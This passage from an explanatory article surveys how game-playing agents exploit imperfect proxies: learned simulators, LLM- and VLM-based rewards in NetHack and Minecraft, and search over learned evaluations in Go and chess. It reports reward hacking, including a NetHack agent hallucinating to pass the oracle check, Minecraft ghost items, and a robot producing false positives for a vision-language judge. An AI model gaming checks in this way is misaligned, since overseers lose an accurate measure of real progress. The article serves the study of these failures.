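| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
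| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, so almost any behaviour earned a nearly perfect score without the agent having to discover an exploit. Evolution therefore had no basis for selecting one controller over another, which explains why the resulting agent played the real game no better than a random player. At 1.00, where the simulator used the network's predictions unaltered, the agent did learn to dodge, but it still survived 277 fewer steps on average in the real game than in the simulator.

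More randomness makes exploits less reliable. To stop the monsters from firing, the agent has to steer the simulator's memory, which works only if the memory responds predictably. When the same movements sometimes lead to a fireball and sometimes don't, an agent that relies on them dies early in some of its 16 games, and one that can dodge gets a better average. The extra noise also made the simulated fireballs harder to avoid than real ones, which is probably why the agent trained at temperature 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the simulator.

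With too much randomness, the agent sometimes dies through bad luck. Survival then depends less on the controller, so evolution selects good controllers less reliably. At 1.30 the real score fell to 753, just enough to solve the task. But that agent was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 139 instead of 556. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid early deaths might have preferred it.

Simulated scores alone can't identify the best temperature, since 0.10 has the highest simulated score and 1.30 the lowest. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the agents in the real game to find that 1.15 was better. The exact optimum is uncertain because each row seems to describe a single trained agent, but the jump in real score between 0.50 and 1.00 is far too large to come from luck in 100 games. The table also covers only finished agents, so it doesn't show whether their real scores rose during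 training before they fell.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

The simulator's errors accumulate, because each predicted code becomes an input to the next prediction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to rule out any pair of policies where the simulator prefers one by more than ε points and the real game prefers the other by more than ε. This is guaranteed if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no more than

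H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. A simulator 100 times as accurate raises it only to 101. If we treat the 2,100 steps of Take Cover as the horizon and accept disagreements of up to 100 steps, δ can be at most about 0.0024 percent. A network trained only on random play is very unlikely to be that accurate in every situation. But the formula describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

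Many later agents therefore use short simulated runs. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports that these typically last 15 to 20 steps and start from real states. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when its agent swung up a simulated two-link pendulum, which it attributes to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. But an agent that simulates only 20 steps must also estimate what happens afterwards, usually with another network, and that estimate can be wrong too.

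### Minecraft agents that learn from recordings

Researchers have since moved from one room in Doom to Minecraft, where an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, the first agent to find diamonds from scratch without human data. The agent took up to 100 million steps in the real game, which gave its simulator fresh data about its current behaviour, much as online labelling does for a reward model.

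Its successor, Dreamer 4, was trained entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). One large network learned to predict the next video frames from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Small additional networks, called heads, learned to predict the player's actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. The head that predicts actions became the policy, so the agent began by imitating people. It then practised in the simulator, where the reward head scored its progress.

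With this design, either the simulated game or the learned reward can mislead the agent. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive how best to divide limited data between learning the two. In Dreamer 4, the simulator and the reward both stayed fixed while the agent practised, as did the reward models that misled new agents in Atari.

Several features of the training kept Dreamer 4 close to the recordings. Every simulated run started from a moment in recorded play, and a penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from a frozen copy of the imitating policy. Updates depended on whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, but not on the size of the difference, which should limit the effect of a single greatly overrated outcome.

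Hafner and colleagues also took care not to make the simulator predict success more often than it occurs in the real game. Half of the training sequences were selected because they showed a player completing a task, and learning to predict frames from these might have skewed the simulator's predictions. The researchers used these sequences to teach the agent how to act and what earns reward, but trained the simulator to predict frames only from the other half, a uniform sample of play.

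Practice in the simulator improved play in the real game. Over 1,000 hour-long games, the share in which the agent crafted an iron pickaxe rose from 16.9 to 29.0 percent, and the average time to craft one fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The agent found diamonds in 0.7 percent of games, while the imitating policy never found any. A few early steps became slightly less reliable. For example, the share of games in which the agent obtained cobblestone fell from 97.2 to 95.9 percent. Frozen stand-ins can therefore be useful, but the published comparisons don't remove the safeguards one at a time, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

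The simulator's memory covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues call the simulator "far from a full clone of the game" and suggest adding small amounts of corrective data from real play.

A newer system doesn't practise in a simulator, so it isn't pushed towards behaviour that scores too highly in one. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, train one network to generate video of what an expert would do next and another to predict which actions would produce that video. The agent makes each new plan from frames it has actually seen, so errors in earlier plans don't build up. When trained on recordings that included the players' actions, it found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. The improvement may not come from the approach alone, because the video network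 has 14 billion parameters, against 2 billion for all of Dreamer 4, and had already been trained on other video.

### Fresh games for the simulator

Kieto's experiments show what can happen during training when the safeguards are missing. The game is a MOBA, in which two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers. The policy controlled one team and trained only in a learned simulator, in runs of up to 1,400 steps. After every update, it played real matches against the game's built-in opponent. The policy didn't learn from these matches directly, but Kieto's system used the results to decide when to reset training and which versions of the policy to keep.

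Two early training runs reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. Kieto reset them nine times in total, but the collapse kept coming back. Nothing looked wrong in the simulator. The simulated reward, simulated deaths and other internal measures correlated with real wins at no more than 0.37 in absolute value. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The simulator gave too much reward for collecting experience safely, and a penalty for dying discouraged fighting further.

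The simulator had been accurate about tower falls on its original recordings, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred. Kieto kept retraining it while the policy trained, drawing a quarter of every batch from the policy's latest hundred real games. This brought the predicted number of tower falls to within 16 percent of the real number. Kieto also removed the penalty for dying and kept the policy close to the version with the best record in real games.

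With these changes, the policy won 70.2 percent of 600 real games from one side of the map, compared with 33.7 percent before the continuous retraining began. It won none from the other side, but the supplied opponent also won none from that side when it played against itself. When Kieto kept everything else the same, retraining the simulator added 9.2 percentage points to the win rate. In a separate test, tying the policy to an earlier version of itself was enough to prevent the collapse.

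The policy still had the weaknesses of its simulator. Heroes died 2.4 times as often in real games as in the simulator, which also reproduced only 17 percent of real stuns, which briefly disable a hero. The policy won by taking towers across the map and hardly ever fought as a group. The method also used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, so it would be hard to apply where real trials are slow or dangerous.

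Robot researchers have developed a similar loop. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's behaviour back into the simulator because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits.

Without new recordings, people may still be able to point out the simulator's mistakes. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) fits the simulator to comparisons of simulated clips, using the Bradley-Terry model. The judge chooses the more realistic clip rather than the more successful one. A judge of success might reward an agent for walking through a wall, because it would reach the exit of a maze sooner.

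The simulator's accuracy at predicting moves in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent with 1,600 comparisons labelled by a synthetic oracle. These comparisons were concentrated on clips where several copies of the simulator disagreed. Choosing clips without regard to disagreement raised accuracy only to 93.2 percent. A maze of that size has up to 400 combinations of square and move, so even at 97.2 percent accuracy about 11 predictions could be wrong, and a single false gap in a wall may be enough for an agent to exploit.

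## NetHack agents rewarded by a language model's preferences

A language model can also compare pieces of play if the game describes its events in words. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, does so in short messages such as "You kill the newt!" To win, the player explores more than 50 levels of a randomly generated dungeon, finds the Amulet of Yendor and carries it back to the surface, which players call ascension. Death is permanent, and the next game takes place in a new dungeon.

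A winning game of NetHack lasts hundreds of thousands of steps. An agent that starts by moving at random will practically never win, so a reward for winning alone would be zero in practically every game and give the agent almost nothing to learn from. Researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a deeper level.

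### Camping on the early levels

The NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition, ranked agents by how often they ascended and broke ties by median score. No agent ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there without trying to go deeper.

Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, trace this partly to the ranking, which used the median score. Each agent had to play every type of character, and some types are much weaker than others. If the median is 5,300 points, raising a strong character's score from 6,000 to 30,000 leaves it unchanged, while keeping a weak character alive a little longer can improve it. Some agents therefore stayed on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous, and some ended a game once they had enough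 points. Staying there probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food.

The three best agents were hand-written programs, so their programmers, rather than a training process, had optimised the score. The organisers concluded that many teams had optimised it at the expense of progress towards ascension.

Over its whole range, the score is a reasonable guide to good play. Human games that ended in ascension averaged 6.98 million points, although a player can ascend with as few as 12,200. The competition's winning agent had a median score of 5,300, and at that level an agent can gain points without getting any closer to the amulet. No agent ascended, so the competition couldn't reveal a Goodhart drop in ascensions. To see whether a higher score comes with real progress, researchers have to use an intermediate measure, such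 as how deep the agent goes.

### From game messages to rewards

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) replaced the human judge with Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 read only the game's messages, which appear on 10 to 20 percent of screens, and did not see the map or play the game.

The researchers collected messages from agents at various stages of training on the score, and drew 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they asked Llama 2 to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages and pick the better one or neither. In the standard prompt, they asked it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

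Next they fitted a small neural network to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, much as the Atari projects did with human labels. The network gives each message m a score R(m), which they rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They kept the network frozen while agents trained on its scores.

The agent does not receive R(m) itself. Its reward is

R(m) / N³ if R(m) is at least the median, and 0 otherwise

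where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold removes noise from the less promising messages, and the division stops the agent from earning reward by repeating one event. Suppose "You kill the newt!" has an R of 1. The first newt earns 1 point, the second 1/8 and the third 1/27. The table shows the total from killing newts under three rules.

| Newts killed | No division | Divided by N | Divided by N³ |
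|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.198 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.202 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1.202 |

When the reward is divided by the cube of N, all the newts after the first add about a fifth of a point in total, while ten different messages with the same R would earn 10 points. Dividing by N alone would make farming newts slower, but the total would still grow without limit.

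When Klissarov and colleagues didn't divide the reward by the message count, the agent fell into endless loops. Llama 2 had favoured messages about items such as armour and weapons, and the agent kept trying to interact with these items although its controls didn't allow it. The boat in CoastRunners also circled because it could collect the same reward repeatedly. Even with the division, an agent can earn reward from minor events if they vary enough, because the count treats each exact wording as a separate message. Killing a newt and killing a gecko produce different messages, as do finding 2 gold pieces and finding 4.

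### Outscoring agents trained on the score

Agents trained only on this learned reward reached a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score. Agents trained on a combination of the two did better still.

Agents trained on the score alone rushed down the dungeon for the points each new level brings, before they were strong enough to survive there. Agents trained on the learned reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both built up their fighting skills first and then went down, which shortened their lives but earned them more gold and points.

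Klissarov and colleagues think the learned reward helps because it favours events that can lead to progress later. "The door opens." was among the messages with the highest rewards. Opening a door earns no points, but there may be gold or a staircase behind it, and an agent trained on the score has to discover that connection. The learned reward therefore behaves somewhat like an estimate of future reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same property did harm by keeping the agent on the ladder. In NetHack, an agent that kept opening and closing a door would soon earn almost nothing, because the reward is divided by N³.

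The score also didn't collapse with the frozen reward model as it did in Hero. One likely reason is that the model read only short messages written by the game's developers. An agent can change how often a message appears, but it can't create new messages the way an Atari agent can produce an unfamiliar screen. The reward also didn't depend much on how well the original games were played. Performance dropped only slightly when the researchers discarded all messages from games with more than 700 points, although it broke down when they lowered the limit to 400.

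In 99.4 percent of games, agents trained on the score killed the pet that accompanies the player, because killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills the agent could have made. Agents trained on the learned reward killed it in 33.4 percent, with wide variation between runs. Messages about hurting the pet ranked among the lowest in Llama 2's preferences, but the threshold turns low rewards into zeros, so the agent was never penalised for them. Agents trained on the learned reward probably killed the pet less often because they had less to gain from doing so.

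### Hallucinating the oracle

The oracle is a character who lives at least five levels down. In the oracle task, an agent gets a reward of 50 for standing next to her and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained with both the task's reward and the learned reward succeeded in about 30 percent of games.

Klissarov and colleagues watched these games and found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster with a hallucinogenic corpse, which it killed and ate. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a randomly chosen character that keeps changing. The agent then found a monster and stayed near it, without fighting back when attacked, until the monster happened to look like the oracle. Because the oracle's symbol was now beside the agent,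 the program that checks for success counted the task as complete.

The agent had to avoid fighting because it needed time for a monster to take on the oracle's appearance. Suppose a monster's appearance changes every turn and is equally likely to be any of 400 characters. The probability that an agent standing next to it would have seen it as the oracle at least once is about 1 percent after five turns and about 39 percent after 200.

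Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that separately lead to aligned behaviour can cause misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises them together. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never discovered the hallucination trick, and agents trained on the learned reward alone had no reason to use it.

It is doubtful, though, whether the task's reward was ever aligned. Agents trained on it alone didn't succeed at all, so it looked harmless mainly because nobody had optimised it effectively. The combined reward also weighted it heavily. The researchers multiplied the task's reward by 10 and the learned reward by 0.1, so one sighting of the oracle was worth 500, while a new message with an R of 1 was worth 0.1. Once the agent had hallucinated the oracle a few times, it would have needed 5,000 such messages to make up for missing one sighting.

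### Which proxy failed

The fault was in the hand-written program that checked for success. It tested whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, not whether the agent had reached her. Klissarov and colleagues corrected it by also requiring that the agent not be hallucinating. With the learned reward unchanged, agents then found the real oracle in some games, though less often than they had passed the original check.

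The learned reward still contributed by giving the agent the skills to reach the exploit. It rewarded killing monsters and encouraged survival, which gave the agent time to encounter a yellow mold. Messages asking whether to eat a corpse were also among the most highly rewarded, which may have led the agent to try eating the mold.

The researchers removed the exploit by rewording Llama 2's prompt, without correcting the check. The new prompt meant nearly the same thing, but asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message more likely to show improvement. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. It would have been hard to tell from the two prompts which one would lead to hallucination. When the goal was a high score, the same rewording made no significant difference. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that a task with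 a narrow definition of success is more sensitive to such changes.

The recorded success rate in this task was itself a proxy, although it seemed to measure the true return. It rose along with the agent's reward, so comparing the two would have revealed no gap. The exploit was discovered only because someone watched the games.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar fault in Minecraft, where OpenAI took an agent that had learned to imitate videos of human play and trained it further with a hand-written reward for obtaining items. If the player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The reward program counted these ghost items, but the agent couldn't use them, so it never learned to make the tools that required the real ones.

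A version of the agent that had trained further on the first few minutes of human games did not use this exploit. It already crafted real tools reliably, and a ghost crafting table would have kept it from the larger rewards that came later. Greater skill made the exploit less attractive in Minecraft but made it possible in NetHack, where the false sighting earned the full reward in the oracle task and left the agent no later reward to lose.

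### Fresh labels and separate skills

Motif needed a large collection of messages before training could start. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement through online labelling, with a language model instead of a person labelling the agent's own messages during training. Over 2 billion steps, which took less than a day, an 8-billion-parameter model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04 percent of what the agent saw. The Atari agents got less than a hundredth as many labels.

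In the simplest version, the language model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the system stores the label in a table. Another version compares pairs of messages, as Motif does. The method matched Motif's performance on a range of NetHack tasks. New labels can correct a reward model that has scored an unfamiliar message wrongly, but they would not have prevented the false oracle sightings, because the check for success did not use the labels.

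Another problem is that one reward has to encourage many kinds of behaviour. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained a separate learned reward for each of five skills, such as going down, going up or trading with shopkeepers. A program written by a language model decides when to use each skill. They found that messages alone gave the judge too little context for these skills, so they added the character's dungeon level and experience level, and how these had changed over the past 100 steps.

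The tests asked agents to reach particular places. The table shows how often three kinds of agent did so.

| Destination | Separate learned rewards | One learned reward (Motif) | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| The oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

To pass the second test, the agent must reach the oracle's level rather than find a character who looks like her, so hallucinating should not help. Motif's 2 percent success rate therefore gives a better idea of how often one learned reward gets an agent that deep, although the agent in this test trained without the task's own reward. Agents trained to maximise the score collected many points but rarely reached these places or traded with anyone.

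In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models that play NetHack directly. They gave the models a library of ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, and compared this with choosing single keystrokes. Because the score does not always reflect progress towards winning, they also measured progression. They used records of human games to convert the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level reached into an estimated percentage.

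With skills, the average score rose from 84 to 318 and the average progression from 0.69 to 1.98 percent. Both measures rose, but these agents had not trained on the score, so we can infer little about what heavy optimisation would do. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, reached the fourth level in 84 percent of games with skills and 3 percent with keystrokes, but was still far from winning. When Cupiał and colleagues trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning, they again used the change in score as the reward. Those agents went deeper as they trained, and those with skills gained about seven times as many levels as those with keystrokes, so in these runs the score had not yet become an incentive to camp.

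### Rewards from screenshots

Most games don't describe their events in text, but a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can compare screenshots instead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested several rewards of this kind on four short Minecraft tasks. In their own method and an earlier one, RL-VLM-F, a vision-language model judges which of two screenshots is closer to the goal, and a reward model learns from these judgements. MineCLIP measures how well the screen matches a written description of the task. The table shows the percentage of test games in which the agent completed the task.

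| Reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, frequent | 99 | 38 | 67 | 58 |
| Hand-written, sparse | 84 | 37 | 47 | 15 |
| MineCLIP | 11 | 31 | 20 | 9 |
| RL-VLM-F | 53 | 50 | 47 | 29 |
| VLM-AR3L | 85 | 95 | 70 | 52 |

MineCLIP was trained on Minecraft videos, but it picked the better screenshot in 39 to 56 percent of pairs, where random guessing would get 50 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, picked correctly in 76 to 82 percent. As in NetHack, a learned reward could outperform a hand-written one, most clearly on the task of milking a cow.

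Each percentage comes from only 15 games, five for each of three training runs. The results are for each run's best checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the agent that performed best. If an agent had improved and then got worse while its learned reward kept rising, the table would show only the peak. Choosing that checkpoint may also require the true result, which would be unavailable in a task that had to rely on a learned reward.

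Chen and colleagues found that a reward for single screenshots drifted during training. When they scored the same expert recording with the reward model at 512,000 and at 942,000 steps, the rewards differed substantially. Such a reward also can't represent some goals. In a test called RingWorld, the agent has to keep moving clockwise round a closed track. If each position must have a higher reward than the one before it, then after a full lap the starting position must have a higher reward than itself, which is impossible.

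Their solution adds a second model, which compares the current screen with an earlier one. It gives +1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regress and 0 if neither is clear. If a move from screen A to screen B earns +1, the move back earns −1. An agent therefore can't gain from this part of the reward by going back and forth between two screens, even if the model is wrong about which is better. The same rule would have stopped the boat in the grid-world race from shuffling back and forth.

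Longer loops, however, can earn reward, because the model may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Each lap then earns 3 points. RingWorld's designers want this, but in other environments the same inconsistency could reward an agent for going round in circles.

The clearest measured gap between a vision-language model's reward and real success comes from simulated robots. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify each attempt at fitting a nut onto a peg as a success or a failure. Over five training runs, the model's reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified an attempt as successful too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut, and the robot learned to produce those false positives.

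Their remedy is to improve the instruction that the model receives before training starts. A second model proposes new wordings, and the system tests each one on clips cut from 3 to 10 demonstrations, where the correct answers are known. The score for a wording is

share of failures recognised + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

The small weight reflects how much more harm a false positive does than a false negative. But it also means that an instruction that makes the model always answer "no" scores 1.00, while one that recognises every success but accepts 2 percent of the failures scores 0.99. A perfect instruction scores 1.01. Because the search can get stuck on always answering "no", Gumbsch and colleagues repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result.

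Robots trained with the improved instructions did better than those trained with other vision-language rewards. But the clips come from expert demonstrations, and the failures among them are mostly successes cut short. An instruction that works for all these clips may still result in a reward for a strange failure that only a trained agent would produce.

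## Go and chess programs that search on a learned evaluation

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, but a program has to choose its moves long before the game ends. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can follow every line to the end. Programs instead look part of the way ahead and use a value network to predict the final result from the positions they reach. They choose moves using this prediction, which is a proxy for the true return, the actual result of the game.

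### How search optimises a prediction

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo chose its moves. Its value network gave each position a number between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win. A policy network, trained on moves by human experts, gave each legal move a prior probability. The program then ran many simulations from the current position. Each simulation followed a path through a tree of possible moves, always taking the move with the highest

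Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the move's prior probability and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The bonus u steers the search towards moves it has tried less often. When a simulation reached a new position, the program evaluated it and updated the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

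The search optimises a value that comes mostly from the value network. Averaging limits the effect of an isolated mistake. If the network overrates one of 1,000 averaged positions by a full point, the average rises by only 0.001. However, the search also runs more simulations in parts of the tree with high evaluations, and if the network overrates the neighbouring positions too, the average stays high. As in best-of-n selection, looking at more candidates gives the search more chances to find an error. The optimisation pressure is the number of simulations per move, usually called visits, or the depth for programs that search every line to a fixed depth.

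As a partial safeguard, AlphaGo also played one very fast game to the end from each new position and averaged the result with the network's prediction. The version that used both won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go, dropped the fast games and relied on the network.

### Training on real results

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete games between people. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on games it had not seen. Always predicting an even game would give an error of 1. The network had memorised the results of the training games, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result. A 150-move game therefore provides 150 similar positions but only one independent label.

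The researchers then had AlphaGo's strongest policy network play 30 million games against itself, and took only one position from each. The errors became 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. This test error is not directly comparable with the earlier one because they come from different kinds of game, but the gap between training and testing shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

AlphaZero retrains its network continually on its own games. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give the loss for each position as

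loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the predicted result and z is the actual one. The middle term trains the policy's move probabilities p to match π, which is based on each move's share of the search visits. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

The z in this formula is the main difference from a frozen reward model, because it lets the value network keep learning from games that the rules have scored. If the network overrates a position, the program plays towards that position and loses, and training on the defeat lowers the network's prediction. This resembles online labelling by an oracle that is never wrong about the winner.

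Training on game results doesn't correct every error in the network's evaluations. The results come from the program playing itself, so if both sides overlook the same threat, neither carries it out and the network never learns about it. The network also stays fixed while the program searches for a move, and the search evaluates many positions that never occur in a game. Trudeau and Bowling point out that search improves play only if the network is accurate enough on the positions in the search tree. AlphaZero samples its moves at random only near the start of a game, so it sees less variety later on. Trudeau and Bowling's variant starts many games from positions saved in an archive, which gives more varied positions and more independent results. It learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a small board.

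### When looking further ahead makes moves worse

Suppose a program must choose between two moves. Move A wins whatever the opponent replies. Move B loses to one of the opponent's ten replies and wins against the other nine. The evaluation labels each position as won or lost, and each label independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

If the program looks one move ahead, it labels the position after A and the position after B. Both labels are right 81 percent of the time. The two positions get the same label 18 percent of the time, and the program then guesses, picking A half the time. Overall, it picks A with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

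If the program looks two moves ahead, it labels the 20 positions after the opponent's replies. The minimax rule assumes that the opponent replies as well as possible, so a move counts as won only if all ten of its replies lead to positions labelled won. A is the winning move, but one wrong label among its ten replies is enough to make it look lost. The probability that A counts as won is therefore 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. For B it is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4 percent. The two moves now tie 64 percent of the time, usually because both seem to lose, and the program picks A only 65 percent of the time.

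This effect is called lookahead pathology. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology*, Don Beal discovered it in 1980 using a simple model of minimax, in which values passed up the tree were, to Beal's surprise, less trustworthy than the original evaluations. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, independently proved a general version for trees in which every position where the choice matters has m good moves and n bad ones. For almost any evaluation with independent errors, and all but a few values of m and n, the chance of picking a good move approaches m / (m + n), the same as for a random choice, as the search gets deeper, unless it reaches the end of the game. As in the example, this happens because all the moves get the same value more and more often.

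Pathology nevertheless seemed absent from chess and draughts. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, traced the difference to three factors, and all three show up in the example:

- **Number of moves.** If the opponent has two replies instead of ten, and B loses to one of them, looking two moves ahead finds A 86 percent of the time instead of 65.
- **Local similarity**, which measures how strongly the values of nearby positions are correlated. If the ten positions after a move all have the same result, and the evaluation is right or wrong about all of them together, the figure returns to 90 percent.
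- **Granularity**, the number of distinct values the evaluation can give. With only "won" and "lost", ties are common. A finer scale would break many of them.

Go has many possible moves, which should favour pathology, where searching deeper makes play worse. But a value network scores positions on a fine scale, and positions that differ by one stone usually have similar values. Both properties protect the search against pathology, although the similarity also made AlphaGo's network overfit.

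Searching deeper also has an advantage that the example leaves out, because it evaluates positions closer to the end of the game, where results are often easier to predict. If the error falls from 10 percent to 2 percent at the deeper level, looking two moves ahead does as well as looking one ahead, and if the error falls further, looking two ahead does better.

### The same problem in Monte Carlo tree search

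Monte Carlo tree search averages evaluations, so one mistaken evaluation does less damage. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that averaging has its own weakness. In their artificial games, every position is won for one side or the other. A winning player always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate.

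Suppose the critical rate is 1 and every position has ten moves, so only one move keeps the win. The table shows the share of positions that are won for the first player after that player makes the winning move or a losing one.

| Moves ahead | After the winning move | After a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 90.9% |

After a losing move, the opponent has one reply that wins and nine that give up the win. A search that averages over all replies equally therefore mostly counts blunders. Four moves ahead, the averages for winning and losing differ by 0.1 percentage points, even though every label in the table is correct.

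Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that pathology occurs at a critical rate of 1, even with a perfect evaluation, if the search explores evenly enough. This takes an extreme setting. For a search of 1,000 positions, the exploration constant has to be at least about 8,500, although the evaluations lie between −1 and 1. A normal search soon concentrates on the replies that work. Their experiments matter more in practice, because the pair also observed pathology in these games under a wide range of conditions.

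They also estimated critical rates in chess, using deep searches by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to judge which positions were won. The rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the sampled positions. Later in the game, most positions had a rate below 0.1 or above 0.9, so either almost any move would work or almost none would. Chess therefore contains many positions of the dangerous kind, but the 2010 study by Nau and colleagues found pathology only in certain parts of the game.

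### Chess endgames with known answers

A tablebase lists the correct result for every position with a few pieces left, so researchers can use it to check directly whether search helps. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on all the non-trivial positions in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They counted a mistake whenever the program's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared an early network with a fully trained one, each playing either its policy's first choice or the move chosen by a search with 400 simulations.

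| Endgame | Positions | Early, no search | Early, search | Trained, no search | Trained, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| All nine endgames | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 |

Search removed more than 98 percent of the trained network's mistakes. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, also found large reductions in mistakes for both engines with searches of up to 400 positions. So more search does help in these endgames, as is usually believed.

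There were exceptions. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. Leela's policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability (0.356 against 0.348), but its value network rated the position after the king move higher (0.146 against 0.105). That higher value led searches of up to 1,600 simulations to choose the king move. At about 2,200 simulations the search tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on the program played the pawn move. In another position, both networks rated a drawing move highest, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the error.

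The first of these moves got worse with a little search and better with a lot, whereas overoptimisation does harm when the optimisation pressure is strong. Haque and colleagues attribute the initial decline to large errors in the value network, which mislead the search until it has run long enough to overcome them.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* that AlphaZero's policy and value predictions contradict each other in many states. The value predictions could also generalise poorly while the policy played optimally. The two may disagree because the policy learns to copy the search, while the value learns to predict results. Lack of data doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a high level of it even in a version of AlphaZero that saw every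 state of its game during training. VISA-VIS, a modified training method described in both works, reduced the disagreement by up to 76 percent.

### Go endgames where longer searches did worse

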